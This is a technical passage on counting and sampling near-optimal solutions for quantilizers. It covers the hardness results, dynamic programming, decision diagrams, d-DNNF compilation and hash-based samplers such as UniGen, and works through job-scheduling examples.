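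Choosing which parcels to load into a van with a weight limit is a knapsack problem. Counting the loads that fit is #P-complete, although filling in a table gives the exact count quickly when the weights are small whole numbers. Jin, Park and Saha (2026), in *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack*, give a deterministic algorithm that approximates the count for n parcels to within a relative error ε, in time that grows roughly as n^2.4/ε^1.4. Gopalan, Klivans and Meka (2010), in *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs*, also allow a fixed number of further limits, such as one on volume. Approximate counts can be used to draw samples, so sampling from all the loads that fit is fast.

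A minimum value differs from the weight limit because it rules out light loads rather than heavy ones. Suppose every parcel is worth as much as it weighs, all the parcels together weigh 2W, and the van can carry W. Deciding whether some load weighs exactly W is the NP-hard partition problem. Now add a decoy parcel that weighs W and is worth W/0.9. It fills the van by itself, and no other load is worth more than W, so the decoy is the best load. The only other loads within 10% of its value are those that weigh exactly W. If there are any, a uniform draw returns one of them at least half the time. A fast sampler would therefore solve the partition problem, even though the best load is easy to find.

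**Assignments.** Counting assignments exactly is #P-complete, but Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda published a fast approximate counter in 2004. *Computational Separations between Sampling and Optimization* (Talwar, 2019) calls it perhaps the most celebrated result of its kind. The counter accepts any table of non-negative numbers, so a planner can enter exp(−β × hours) for each pairing of driver and van and sample from the Gibbs distribution, in which a solution's probability is proportional to exp(−β × objective). This favours assignments with fewer total hours, more strongly as β grows, but it does not sample uniformly from the assignments below a strict limit on total hours.

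**Near-shortest paths.** In an acyclic network, no path can return to where it started. Timetables have this structure because every trip moves forward in time, and so do many other planning problems that dynamic programming solves. Counting all the paths in such a network is easy, but *Counting approximately-shortest paths in directed acyclic graphs* (Mihalák, Šrámek and Widmayer, 2013) proves that counting the paths of length at most L is #P-complete. In its construction, each step adds or subtracts the next number in a list, so a path of length zero splits the list into two groups with equal sums. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, five paths have length at most 0 and three have length at most −1. The other two have length exactly 0 and put 3 in one group and 1 and 2 in the other. Subtracting one count from the other therefore gives the number of solutions to the partition problem. Adding a constant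 to every step removes the negative lengths.

They also give a fast approximate counter, adapted from the knapsack method in *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions* (2010). For each junction and each number a, it computes the smallest length limit that allows at least a paths. The table stays small because it includes only values of a that grow by a factor slightly above 1. Rounding the lengths instead would count the paths under a slightly different limit, and that count can be far off. In the scheduling example, raising the limit from 22 to 23 increases the count from five orders to nine.

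This path problem is the clearest counterexample to the claim that near-optimal sampling is #P-hard. From any junction, completing the path is a smaller instance of the same problem, with a smaller length allowance. Approximate counting and rejection sampling therefore give exactly uniform samples in polynomial time, even though counting the paths exactly is #P-complete.

But this result requires that there be only one limit. If paths must also stay below a second limit, such as fuel use, Mihalák and colleagues prove that a fast counter with any finite error factor would imply P = NP. Such a counter would still distinguish zero paths from one, and it is NP-hard to decide whether any path meets both limits. They do give a fast approximate counter for the case where one of the two limits can shift slightly.

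**Integer programs.** In 1994, Alexander Barvinok gave a polynomial-time algorithm that exactly counts the whole-number solutions of a set of linear inequalities, provided the number of variables is fixed. A limit on a linear objective is one more inequality, so the algorithm can also count near-optimal solutions, and these exact counts can be used to sample them exactly uniformly. The method suits a planner choosing how many vans of each of four sizes to buy, but it doesn't help with ordering jobs, because the number of variables grows with the number of jobs.

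**Tours.** If every pair of stops has a direct link, any order of the n stops is a valid round trip, so shuffling the stops gives a uniform draw from the (n − 1)!/2 trips. Sampling only from the short trips can be much harder. It is NP-hard to decide whether a road network has a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a round trip that visits every junction exactly once. Take 20 junctions, and set the distance to 1 for pairs that share a road and to 4 for all other pairs. A trip that uses only roads has length 20, and any other trip has length at least 23. If a road-only trip exists, every trip within 10% of the optimum is road-only, so a single near-optimal sample would show whether the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

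The argument uses distances that couldn't occur on a map, because a direct step of length 4 can join the same two points as two steps of length 1. For straight-line distances in the plane, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell found polynomial-time algorithms in the 1990s that get within any fixed percentage of the shortest tour's length. These algorithms produce one good tour rather than sampling fairly from all the good tours.

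### Knowing q takes two counts

With a uniform base distribution, q is the number of near-optimal solutions divided by the number of feasible ones. A planner therefore needs both counts to state q, and with it the optimization pressure.

The second count, the number of feasible orders, is easy to overlook because it is n factorial when there are no constraints. Suppose the 2-hour job must come before the 1-hour job, and the 4-hour job before the 3-hour job. Only six of the 24 orders remain feasible, and the best is 2143. A solver that always returns it applies log2(6), or 2.58, bits of pressure, instead of the 4.58 bits that all 24 orders would give. For a factory with hundreds of such constraints, finding this count means counting the linear extensions of a partial order, which is #P-complete.

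Approximate counts are good enough. If both counts are within 10% of the truth, the estimate of q is off by a factor of at most 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22 (0.29 bits). A planner who wants the guarantee to hold should use the smallest q consistent with the estimates, because too large a q understates the possible harm.

If q is large, the planner can estimate it by sampling from the base distribution instead of counting. A few hundred shuffles would give a fair estimate of 5/24. If q is one in a trillion, the planner needs a trillion draws on average to get one hit. Intermediate limits can help if the planner has a sampler for each one. In the example, 13 of the 24 orders score 25 or less, and five of those 13 score 22 or less. The fractions 13/24 and 5/13 multiply to 5/24, and each is easier to estimate than 5/24 because it is larger.

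If the base distribution isn't uniform, the count must be weighted, with each solution contributing its base probability. When the base is known only from a record of past choices, the size of the record severely limits how small a q we can estimate. With a log of 1,000 dispatches, we can estimate that q is about 1/2, but we can't tell whether it is one in a million or one in a billion.

### Sampling and optimization can each be the harder task

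The decoy parcel made optimization trivial and sampling NP-hard. Talwar proves a stronger result of this kind for the problem of finding the longest cycle in a network, where a cycle may not visit any junction twice. He starts from a network for which finding a Hamiltonian cycle is NP-hard and replaces each link with a chain of paired links, so that there are many ways to travel along it. Each Hamiltonian cycle in the original network then corresponds to 2^L longest cycles in the new one, each of length L. He also adds a separate ring of length L, which is easy to find.

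The ring is always a longest cycle, so an optimizer can return it. A sampler from the Gibbs distribution at large β, with longer cycles counting as better, should return the ring almost always if the original network has no Hamiltonian cycle, and with probability at most 1/2^L if it has one. A single draw therefore shows, almost certainly, whether the original network has a Hamiltonian cycle, which is NP-hard to decide. The two probabilities are so far apart that even a very inaccurate sampler could be used to distinguish the cases, and Talwar shows that sampling to within a total variation distance of 0.99 is still NP-hard for large networks of this kind.

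Talwar also gives examples where sampling is easy and optimization is hard. In one, the function is defined on a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, and its values at any two points differ by at most the distance between them. The function could be flat except for a small dip at an unknown place, and finding the dip requires searching nearly the whole ball. For d = 20 and an accuracy of 0.05, Talwar's bound is about 10^14 evaluations. Sampling from the Gibbs distribution at β = 1 takes about seven evaluations on average, using an algorithm that draws random points and rejects some of them. The dip is so small that a correct sampler rarely has to return a point inside it.

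This helps a quantilizer only when q is fairly large. In that case, shuffling and retrying takes about 1/q draws, however hard the optimum is to find. In Talwar's examples, the sampling time grows exponentially with β. As β increases, the Gibbs distribution concentrates on the best solutions, so a sampler for very large β is also an optimizer.

The change from easy to hard can also be abrupt. Suppose a workshop chooses jobs to run at the same time, and no two can use the same tool. A valid selection of k jobs has weight w^k, so w = 1 gives the uniform distribution and a larger w favours selections with more jobs. If each job conflicts with exactly Δ others, the critical value of w is (Δ − 1)^(Δ − 1)/(Δ − 2)^Δ. Weitz showed that the weighted version of almost-uniform sampling takes polynomial time below this value, and Sly and Sun showed that it is NP-hard above it. Talwar carries this threshold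 over to continuous functions.

The critical value of w is about 1.05 for five conflicts per job and 0.76 for six. With five, a uniform draw from all valid selections (w = 1) is fast, but raising w to 1.1 makes sampling NP-hard. With six, even the uniform draw is NP-hard, although finding a valid selection is trivial because the workshop can run a single job.

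## Exact sampling by dynamic programming and knowledge compilation

Exact counting is hard in the worst case, but many real instances have enough structure for a computer to count their near-optimal solutions exactly. A sampler that uses exact counts is exactly uniform, so M = 1 and the quantilizer keeps its whole guarantee. However, storing the counts can take more memory than any computer has.

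### Counting by score

Dynamic programming solves each distinct subproblem once and reuses the answer. In the four-job example, a subproblem is the set of jobs still to run. Starting with 12 or 21 leaves the same subproblem, jobs 3 and 4. Measured from when the first of them starts, their finishing times total 10 hours in the order 34 and 11 in the order 43. The program stores each objective value with the number of orders that attain it, as the pairs (10, 1) and (11, 1).

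It builds the pairs for larger sets from those for smaller ones. A job of length a that starts a group of k jobs delays all k finishing times by a, so the program adds k × a to the values for the rest of the group. At the last step, it has this table for all 24 orders:

| First job | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
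| 2-hour | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3-hour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4-hour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Any | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

From the bottom row, a planner can read off q for any threshold, or the threshold for any q.

To draw one of the five near-optimal orders, the program picks a random whole number from 1 to 5 and looks up the order with that number in dictionary order. If it picks 4, the order starts with the 2-hour job, because only three qualifying orders start with the 1-hour job. The 2-hour job adds 8 hours and leaves an allowance of 14. Both qualifying orders that start this way continue with the 1-hour job, which adds 3 and leaves 11. The last two jobs fit in either order, and 34 comes before 43, so the draw is 2134. Each number belongs to exactly one order, so every order has probability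 1/5. This kind of lookup is called direct access. *Enhancing Query Efficiency for d-DNNF Representations Through Preprocessing* (2026) notes that it also allows sampling without repetition. A planner who wants several different orders can draw different numbers.

The program can use the same table to handle ties at the threshold. It first chooses a score with the right probability, then draws uniformly from the orders with exactly that score. If the base distribution isn't uniform, the program can store total base probabilities instead of counts, as long as it can compute those probabilities step by step from the information it tracks.

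With 20 jobs there are about a million sets, compared with 2.4 × 10^18 orders. If the jobs take 1, 2, ..., 20 hours, the best total is 1,540 hours and a 10% margin allows 154 more. The program can ignore completions that exceed the best for their set by more than 154 hours, so it needs at most 155 counts per set, or 163 million in all. For routes it must also track where the van is, which gives about 10 million combinations of set and location for 20 stops, before counting the different possible scores. With 40 jobs there are 1.1 trillion sets, too many for an ordinary computer.

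### Treewidth

Every job in a sequence can affect every other, but many planning problems are more local. Draw a point for each decision and a line between any two that share a constraint or a term of the objective. A tree decomposition arranges the decisions in overlapping groups, with links that join the groups into a tree, so that:

- every decision belongs to at least one group,
- any two decisions joined by a line appear together in some group,
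- the groups that contain a given decision form one connected part of the tree.

The width of such an arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest possible width. A tree has treewidth 1, a ring has 2, and a k × k grid of points has k. If every pair of the n decisions interacts, the treewidth is n − 1.

Suppose 40 shops stand along a street. A morning delivery takes 1 hour and an afternoon delivery takes 2, and neighbouring shops can't both have mornings because they share a loading bay. Each group is a pair of neighbours, so the treewidth is 1. The program moves along the street and keeps separate lists for the two options at the latest shop:

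| Shops covered | Last delivery in the morning | Last delivery in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (3, 1), (4, 1) |
| 3 | (4, 1), (5, 1) | (5, 2), (6, 1) |

The pair (5, 2) means that two plans take 5 hours. For 40 shops there are 267,914,296 valid plans, but neither list ever has more than 21 pairs. To draw a plan, the program works back from the last shop and chooses each option in proportion to its count. If the street forks, the program combines the branches by adding their hours and multiplying their counts.

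In general, the program needs a list for every combination of choices within a group. With two options per decision, each group needs up to 2,048 lists for treewidth 10 and 2.2 trillion for treewidth 40. If the program treated a limit on the total score as another constraint, it would link all the decisions. Tracking the score as a number avoids this, but the lists must then be short.

### Large scores and rounding

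The lists are short only if few different scores occur. In the 20-job example, recording job lengths to the second raises the number of possible values within the margin from 155 to 554,401. In the worst case, every solution has a different score, so the list has one entry per solution.

Martin Dyer showed in 2003 that rounding the weights keeps the dynamic program small for knapsack loads, which are #P-complete to count exactly. For n parcels and a weight limit W, his method divides W into n² equal units and rounds each weight down to a whole number of units, so the program needs at most n² + 1 values for the total weight. Rounding down keeps every load that fits but also lets in some that are slightly too heavy. The program draws uniformly from this larger set and redraws whenever the load's true weight exceeds W. The accepted draws are exactly uniform over the loads that fit.

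Rounding lowers each parcel's weight by less than one unit, so every load in the larger set weighs less than W + W/n. If a load is too heavy, its heaviest parcel weighs more than W/n, so removing that parcel makes the load fit. At most n overweight loads can lead to the same valid load, so on average at least one draw in n + 1 succeeds. For 30 parcels, the method needs about 27,000 counts and at most 31 attempts on average. Multiplying the exact count for the rounded weights by the fraction of draws that succeed gives an approximate count for the true weights.

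Other problems may have no such limit on rejections, but a quantilizer with a uniform base doesn't need to reject any orders. Suppose the planner rounds the lengths of 20 jobs down to whole minutes and accepts every order whose total meets the limit after rounding. The accepted set contains all the intended orders and perhaps a few more, so no order is more likely than an intended order would have been without rounding, and the cost guarantee still holds. However, the extra orders exceed the limit. The first job's length counts 20 times in the total, the second job's 19 times, and so on, so they exceed it by less than 210 minutes, or 3.5 hours, compared with a best total of 1,540 hours.

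### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram stores a set of solutions as paths through a network, with one layer for each decision. Two nodes in a layer can merge if they have the same set of completions. Among the five near-optimal orders, 12 and 21 lead to the same node because either can continue with 34 or 43. The start 13 needs its own node because only 24 can follow it. The diagram has eight nodes.

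To count the paths, the program gives the end node a count of 1. Working backwards, it then gives every other node the sum of the counts at the far ends of its arrows. This takes time proportional to the number of arrows. A sampler then follows the arrows from the start, choosing each with probability proportional to the count at its far end.

Binary decision diagrams (BDDs) use only yes-or-no decisions. They skip a decision when both answers lead to the same node, so a counting algorithm has to double the count for each skipped decision. Zero-suppressed decision diagrams (ZDDs) skip a decision when "yes" leads to no solution, so a skipped decision always means "no". ZDDs suit routing, where a trip uses only a small share of the roads.

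*Compact Representation of Near-Optimal Integer Programming Solutions* (Serra and Hooker, 2017) shows how to build a diagram for near-optimal solutions alone. The method first gets the optimal value from an ordinary solver. It then fixes one variable at a time, merges nodes that have the same constraints left to satisfy, and discards a node once a bound shows that all its completions exceed the score limit.

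Their diagrams may contain spurious paths, which represent worse or even infeasible solutions, as long as each scores above the limit. These extra paths can make a diagram smaller. In one of their examples, the three solutions that score at most 6 need a diagram of five nodes. Allowing a fourth path, which is infeasible and scores 9, lets two nodes merge. A sampler can pick one of the four paths uniformly at random and draw again whenever it gets the fourth, so its output is still uniform over the three solutions. Serra and Hooker prove that if diagrams could also contain infeasible paths that score better than the optimum, deciding whether any path has a score in the permitted range would be NP-complete.

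They tested 12 small problems from MIPLIB, a library of integer programs. These four results are for the widest margins they tried:

| Problem | Solutions within the margin | Nodes in a search tree | Diagram | Smallest diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p0040 | 519,216 | 2,736,899 | 2,950 nodes, 2.6 s | 831 nodes, 620 s |
| air01 | 16,899 | 5,058,113 | 61,652 nodes, 340 s | 61,652 nodes, 11,000 s |
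| p0201 | 34,504 | 2,326,052 | 107,312 nodes, 1,900 s | 6,627 nodes, 7,700 s |
| sentoy | 85,401 | 1,868,562 | 1,754,681 nodes, 3,800 s | 101,618 nodes, 12,000 s |

For sampling, the ordinary diagram is often good enough. On air01, searching for a smaller one took about three more hours and found none. The smallest diagram never grows when the margin shrinks. At typical margins, Serra and Hooker report a few hundred or a few thousand nodes and construction times from seconds to minutes.

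*Interval-Memoized Backtracking on ZDDs for Fast Enumeration of All Lower Cost Solutions* (2022), by Shin-ichi Minato and co-authors, takes a ZDD of all feasible solutions and extracts the ones below a score limit. The method saves work by remembering ranges of limits that permit the same completions. In the job example, starting with job 1 and then job 2 leaves 12 hours for the last two jobs, and the reverse order leaves 11. Both orders of the last two jobs fit in any allowance of 11 hours or more, so the program can solve one case and reuse the answer for the other. The number of ranges depends on how often the set of permitted completions changes as the limit varies, not on how many digits the scores have. *Fast enumeration of all cost-bounded solutions for combinatorial problems using ZDDs* lists "quality-controlled random sampling" among the applications, and a quantilizer with a uniform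 base needs this kind of sampling.

### Circuits that can be counted

A decision diagram handles decisions one after another, even when some have nothing to do with each other. Deterministic decomposable negation normal form (d-DNNF), which *On the tractable counting of theory models* introduced, can store independent parts separately. It is a circuit of ANDs and ORs over yes-or-no variables and their negations, with two restrictions:

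- The branches of an AND share no variables (decomposability), so the counter can multiply their counts.
- No solution satisfies two branches of the same OR (determinism), so the counter can add their counts.

The counter also has to double a branch's count for each variable the branch leaves free. With these rules, counting takes time linear in the circuit's size.

Suppose exactly one of vans A and B goes out, and at least one of C and D. The two conditions share no vans, so they can be branches of an AND. There are two ways to meet the first. The second has two branches. One sends out C and leaves D free, which gives two ways, and the other keeps C in and sends out D, which gives one. The total is 2 × (2 + 1) = 6. A sampler handles the two conditions independently. For the second, it sends out C with probability 2/3 and tosses a fair coin for D. Otherwise, it keeps C in and sends out D.

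Determinism matters for sampling as well as counting. If the circuit had just "C or D", a sampler might pick one van at random to send out, then toss a coin to decide whether the other goes too. The two vans would then go out together half the time instead of a third of the time, so M would be 1.5.

Turning a problem into such a form is called knowledge compilation. It may take hours, but the planner only has to do it once. Lai, Meel and Yap (2022) prove in *CCDD* that sampling from their compiled form is exactly uniform. After one counting pass, each draw takes time proportional to the number of variables. Their form extends d-DNNF by storing each pair of variables that always agree or always disagree, such as A and B above, as a single choice.

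Several samplers use these ideas:

- **KUS** compiles the constraints to d-DNNF, counts, and then samples from the circuit.
- **BDDSampler** works in a similar way, but, as *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) points out, the user has to supply a BDD.
- **SPUR** samples while a program called sharpSAT is still counting, so it doesn't need to keep the whole circuit. In the job example, it would finish the three orders that start with the 1-hour job and hold one of them at random. After finding two more that start with the 2-hour job, it would replace the held order with one of those with probability 2/5. Each order again has probability 1/5.
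- **Smarch** builds a sample by calling sharpSAT again and again, as *Exploiting d-DNNFs for Repetitive Counting Queries on Feature Models* (2023) describes.

KUS and SPUR take constraints as logical clauses, so the planner has to translate the score limit into clauses, usually with extra variables for the running total. Each schedule must determine the values of those variables, or the sampler will sample uniformly from encodings instead of schedules.

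A proof that a sampler is uniform doesn't rule out bugs in its code, so researchers also test its output statistically. Rounding errors matter much less. Standard floating-point counts are accurate to about one part in 10^16, so even after a thousand decisions, M exceeds 1 by far less than a billionth.

### How large a problem can be

Lai and colleagues ran each sampler on 1,114 problems, allowing an hour, one processor core and 4 GB of memory to produce 1,000 samples for each problem. SPUR succeeded on 648, KUS on 594, and their own sampler, ExactUS, on 780. Results varied widely by field, with ExactUS succeeding on 192 of 243 planning problems but only 89 of 221 in program synthesis. None of the problem groups covered scheduling or routing with a score limit, so these rates are at best a rough guide for a dispatcher.

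Using more processors allows more problems to be compiled within a time limit, but the gain is less than proportional. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF*, divide a problem into non-overlapping cases and compile them on separate processors, each of which keeps its own circuits. To sample, a coordinator adds up the processors' solution counts, draws a random number, and retrieves the corresponding solution from the processor that holds it. On problems from the 2025 Model Counting Competition, with a limit of 15 minutes each, the single-processor compiler d4 finished 76. The new system finished 69 with one worker, 83 with two workers and 113 with 127 workers.

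Some problems took longer after Xu and colleagues split them, probably because the split disrupted the order in which d4 considers variables. That order can greatly affect the size of a decision diagram. Suppose 20 vans each need a yes or no for the morning and the same answer for the afternoon. If the diagram covers all the mornings first, its middle layer needs 2^20 nodes, one for each combination of answers. If it covers each van's afternoon right after its morning, 61 nodes are enough for the whole diagram.

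Which compiler produces the smaller circuit also depends on the problem. On squaring12, d4 produced a circuit with 470 million links, and Lai and colleagues' compiler produced one with 5.4 million. On bmc-galileo-8, d4's circuit was the smaller one, with 13 million links compared with 80 million. A planner whose first compiler runs out of memory may well succeed with another.

Some sets have no small circuit. Suppose n jobs can run in any order, and each pair of job and position has a yes-or-no variable that records whether the job takes that position. Replacing every AND in a d-DNNF for these orders with multiplication and every OR with addition gives an arithmetic circuit that computes the permanent without subtraction. Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that such a circuit needs at least n(2^(n−1) − 1) multiplications, which is about 10 million for 20 jobs and 22 trillion for 40.

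Yet sampling from all orders is easy, because the planner can shuffle the jobs. Assignments of drivers to vans also have a fast almost-uniform sampler, although the same lower bound applies when every driver can take every van. A failed compilation is therefore weak evidence that other methods would fail to draw the sample. The failure is at least visible, because the compiler returns nothing instead of a biased draw. The planner loses that advantage if the software then returns the solver's single best answer.

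## Near-uniform sampling with random hash constraints

A hash-based sampler lists only a few dozen near-optimal solutions at a time, whereas a compiled circuit has to represent all of them at once. The sampler adds random constraints that divide the near-optimal set into cells of similar size, uses a SAT solver to list the solutions in one cell, and picks one of them. The exactly uniform sampler of Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank works this way too, but it has to check the size of every cell. Practical versions check only the cell they draw from, so their output is not exactly uniform.

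In return, they can handle problems that are too large to compile. When Chakraborty and colleagues tested UniWit, their 2013 sampler, they tried to build binary decision diagrams for 21 circuits with more than 95 inputs. The construction ran out of time or memory on 18, while UniWit produced samples for all 21.

### Cutting up the five orders

The random constraints are parity constraints, also called XOR constraints. Each one specifies whether the number of "yes" values among some of the yes-or-no variables must be even or odd.

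Three binary variables are enough to describe the five near-optimal orders. They show whether jobs 1 and 2, jobs 2 and 3, and jobs 3 and 4 have swapped places compared with 1234, with 1 for a swap. The codes are 000 for 1234, 100 for 2134, 010 for 1324, 001 for 1243 and 101 for 2143.

To make a cut, the sampler includes each variable with probability 1/2 and tosses a coin for even or odd. If it includes only the first variable, the orders split three to two, as in the earlier two-cell example, so the maximum density ratio M is 1.25. If it includes only the middle variable, the cut separates 1324 from the other four orders, so the sampler returns 1324 half the time and M is 2.5.

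A sampler that makes a new cut for every draw averages out most of this unevenness. Of the eight possible sets of variables, six split the orders three to two, one splits them four to one, and the empty set leaves all five on the even side. If the coin selects the odd side for the empty set, the sampler fails and starts again. Overall, 1324 has a probability of 0.213 and each of the others has 0.197, which makes M about 1.07. If the sampler also rejects any cell that doesn't hold two or three orders, M falls to 1.04, but one attempt in four fails. A planner who reused one cut for a month of schedules to save time could have an M of 2.5 for the whole month.

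### UniGen step by step

Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2014), in *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator*, introduced UniGen, which adds an upper limit on each solution's probability. The user supplies the constraints as logical clauses, a tolerance ε, and a set of variables for the cuts. UniGen then works as follows:

1. It uses ε to choose a cell size. For ε = 6, the value in the published experiments, the target is 40 solutions, and UniGen accepts cells of 26 to 62.
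2. It asks the SAT solver for solutions until it has more than 62. If there are no more than that, it picks one from the complete list, and the draw is exactly uniform. The five orders fall into this category, as do the 49 near-optimal orders for six jobs.
3. Otherwise, it estimates the number of solutions. The estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with probability at least 80%.
4. From the estimate, it works out the largest number of cuts worth trying, and starts with three fewer. It makes that many random cuts, picks a cell at random and lists its solutions, stopping if there are too many. If the size is unacceptable, it adds one to the number of cuts and makes all of them afresh.
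5. It picks a solution at random from the first acceptable cell, or reports failure after four unacceptable ones.

Suppose there are a million near-optimal schedules and the estimate is correct. UniGen tries 13, 14, 15 and 16 cuts in turn, which give cells of about 122, 61, 31 and 15 schedules on average, so it usually stops at 14 or 15. Later draws can reuse the results of the first three steps.

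The random cuts are 3-independent, so any three solutions fall into cells as if separate coin tosses had placed them. This doesn't extend to four solutions. In the job example, each side of a cut always gets an even number of the orders 1234, 2134, 1243 and 2143, so the sides of any three determine the side of the fourth. 3-independence is enough for UniGen's proof, which fixes the cell of one solution and then depends only on how much the number of other solutions in that cell varies.

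The cuts should use variables that form an independent support, meaning that their values determine the values of all the others. A parity constraint includes half of the available variables on average, so a small support makes the constraints much shorter. One test problem had 486,193 variables but a support of only 31, so its parity constraints averaged 16 variables. UniGen took 13 minutes per solution on this problem, while UniWit, which cuts over all the variables, found none in 20 hours.

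### What the guarantee means for a quantilizer

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if there are N solutions, a run of UniGen returns any given one with probability between 1/((1 + ε)(N − 1)) and (1 + ε)/(N − 1). They also prove that a run succeeds with probability at least 0.62.

The tolerance ε must be above 1.71. The proof sets ε = (1 + κ)(2.23 + 0.48/(1 − κ)²) − 1, where κ controls how far a cell's size may be from the target. Setting κ = 0 would give ε = 1.71, but the target size grows without limit as κ approaches 0. It is about 1,000 solutions at ε = 2 and 40 at ε = 6. The proof's constants come from worst-case estimates, so they don't describe how uneven the output usually is.

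The upper limit applies to a single run, which may fail. A planner who repeats failed runs has to divide the limit by the probability of success, so M is at most about (1 + ε)/0.62. For ε = 6, this bound is 11.3, which adds at most 3.5 bits of optimization pressure. For the smallest permitted tolerance, it is about 4.4 (2.1 bits). The planner can compensate by choosing a larger q. An exact quantilizer with q = 0.1% multiplies the base distribution's expected hidden cost by at most 1,000, and UniGen with ε = 6 gives the same guarantee if it draws from the top 1.13%.

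The measured output was much closer to uniform than this. For a problem with 16,384 solutions, Chakraborty and colleagues drew four million samples from UniGen and four million from an exactly uniform sampler. Each solution should appear about 244 times in each set. The two sets of counts had nearly the same distribution, whereas a sevenfold bias would have made them obviously different.

### Why a lower limit is not enough

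Earlier hash-based samplers have much weaker guarantees for this purpose. XORSample′, which Gomes, Sabharwal and Selman published in 2007, requires the user to choose the number of cuts, so the user needs to know roughly how many solutions there are before starting. If there are 2^s solutions and the user makes s − 9 cuts, XORSample′ returns each solution with at least 78% of its fair probability. UniWit removed the need for this estimate by adding cuts until it found a small enough cell. It guarantees that a successful run returns each solution with at least one eighth of its fair probability.

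UniWit's theorem sets no useful upper limit on each solution's probability, and a quantilizer's guarantee depends on such a limit. A sampler could return one ruinous schedule 87% of the time and still give every other schedule at least an eighth of its uniform probability, as the theorem requires. UniWit showed no sign of behaving like this in Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, where its output was usually more even than that of XORSample′.

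Later work made UniGen faster. UniGen2 (2015) divides the work among several processors. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (Meel, 2017) reports that the approach can handle formulas with up to a million variables. It also describes a method for finding small independent supports automatically, which shortened the parity constraints by up to a factor of 100. UniGen3 followed in 2020. The limits on M above apply to the 2014 algorithm, so a planner who uses a later version should check that version's theorem and settings.

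### Adding the score limit

The sampler also needs a constraint that defines "near-optimal". In the four-job example, each pair of job and position has a yes-or-no variable. A job in first place adds four times its length to the total completion time, a job in second place adds three times its length, and so on. The total is therefore a weighted sum of the 16 variables, and requiring it to be at most 22 is a pseudo-Boolean constraint.

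As with KUS and SPUR, the planner has to translate this limit into clauses with extra variables. If the job variables determine these extra variables, the cuts can leave them out. But some translations leave extra variables free when the total is well below the limit. The job variables are then not an independent support, so the 2014 theorem doesn't apply.

The number of variables in a parity constraint also depends on how the planner encodes the order of the jobs. With 20 jobs and one variable for each pair of job and position, there are 400 variables. Of these, 361 determine the rest, so a constraint includes about 180 variables on average. If the planner instead writes each position as a five-digit binary number, the positions of 19 jobs determine the position of the last, and a constraint includes about 48 of the 95 variables on average.

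Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers accept statements about numbers directly, such as "job B starts at least two hours after job A". For UniGen, Chakraborty and colleagues translated SMT problems into single bits. There are also tools that work on the original constraints:

- SMTApproxMC, which Meel describes, estimates the number of solutions using hash functions on whole numbers instead of single bits.
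- SMTSampler, which Rafael Dutra and co-authors published in 2018, generates varied solutions quickly but doesn't guarantee their distribution.
- LinPB, a solver that Jiong Yang and Kuldeep Meel published in 2021, handles pseudo-Boolean and parity constraints together. They used it for approximate counting.

A planner can build a sampler from an approximate counter, but it has to count again for each choice.

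### Unequal weights

If the base distribution isn't uniform, some near-optimal solutions should be more likely than others. PAWS, which Ermon, Gomes, Sabharwal and Selman published in 2013, gives the more probable solutions more copies. Suppose a planner wants the probability to halve with each extra hour of total completion time. The order 1234 needs four copies, the three orders with a total of 21 hours need two each, and 2143 needs one. Two extra yes-or-no variables can label the copies. Drawing uniformly from the 11 copies and removing the label returns 1234 with probability 4/11 and 2143 with probability 1/11. If the weights aren't powers of two, rounding them up to the next power of two keeps M below 2, not counting any unevenness in the draw itself.

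PAWS estimates the total number of copies, then uses a single number of cuts instead of trying several. Chakraborty and colleagues, who present a competing sampler, point out that PAWS is therefore almost uniform only with probability 1 − δ, where δ depends on parameters that are hard to estimate. Otherwise nothing limits M, so the total probability above the cap could be as high as δ. They did not run PAWS, because the available program doesn't accept clauses, but they expected it to stop scaling at a few thousand variables. WeightGen, in Meel's thesis, is another hash-based sampler for weighted solutions.

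### Why parity constraints slow the solver

A SAT solver sets variables one at a time and works out which other values each choice forces. The clause "A or B or C" forces C to be "yes" as soon as A and B are both "no". But a parity constraint over 48 variables forces nothing until 47 of them have values. Writing the constraint as clauses doesn't help much, because without extra variables, a parity constraint over just 16 variables needs 32,768 clauses.

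The solver also has to prove that it has found every solution in a cell, and standard SAT solvers need exponentially long proofs for some contradictions between parity constraints. CryptoMiniSat, the solver UniGen uses, avoids many of these long proofs by treating parity constraints as linear equations and solving them by elimination.

This makes parity constraints easy on their own, but problems that mix them with ordinary clauses are still hard. *The Hard Problems Are Almost Everywhere For Random CNF-XOR Formulas* (Dudek, Meel and Vardi, 2017) reports CryptoMiniSat's median running time on random problems with one to four clauses and 0.3 to 0.9 parity constraints per variable. An exponential curve fitted best at every combination, even where the solver could handle the clauses and the parity constraints separately in polynomial time. With two clauses and 0.3 parity constraints per variable,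 the time doubled for about every 29 variables added. The experiments stopped at 10 seconds per problem, but if the curve continued, 600 variables would take about 49 minutes.

The growth was fastest near the density at which random problems switch from having solutions to having none. This is a problem for hash-based samplers, which add constraints until only a few dozen solutions remain and so probably work close to that density.

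Making the parity constraints sparser does not reliably help. Dudek and colleagues varied the probability of including each variable and found the same growth rate anywhere between 0.15 and 0.9, and faster growth between 0.05 and 0.1. Sparse constraints also invalidate the proofs of uniformity, which assume a probability of 1/2. Using an independent support is a better way to shorten the constraints, because it reduces the number of variables to choose from and keeps the probability at 1/2. The tests used random clauses, so it is unclear how well these results carry over to scheduling.

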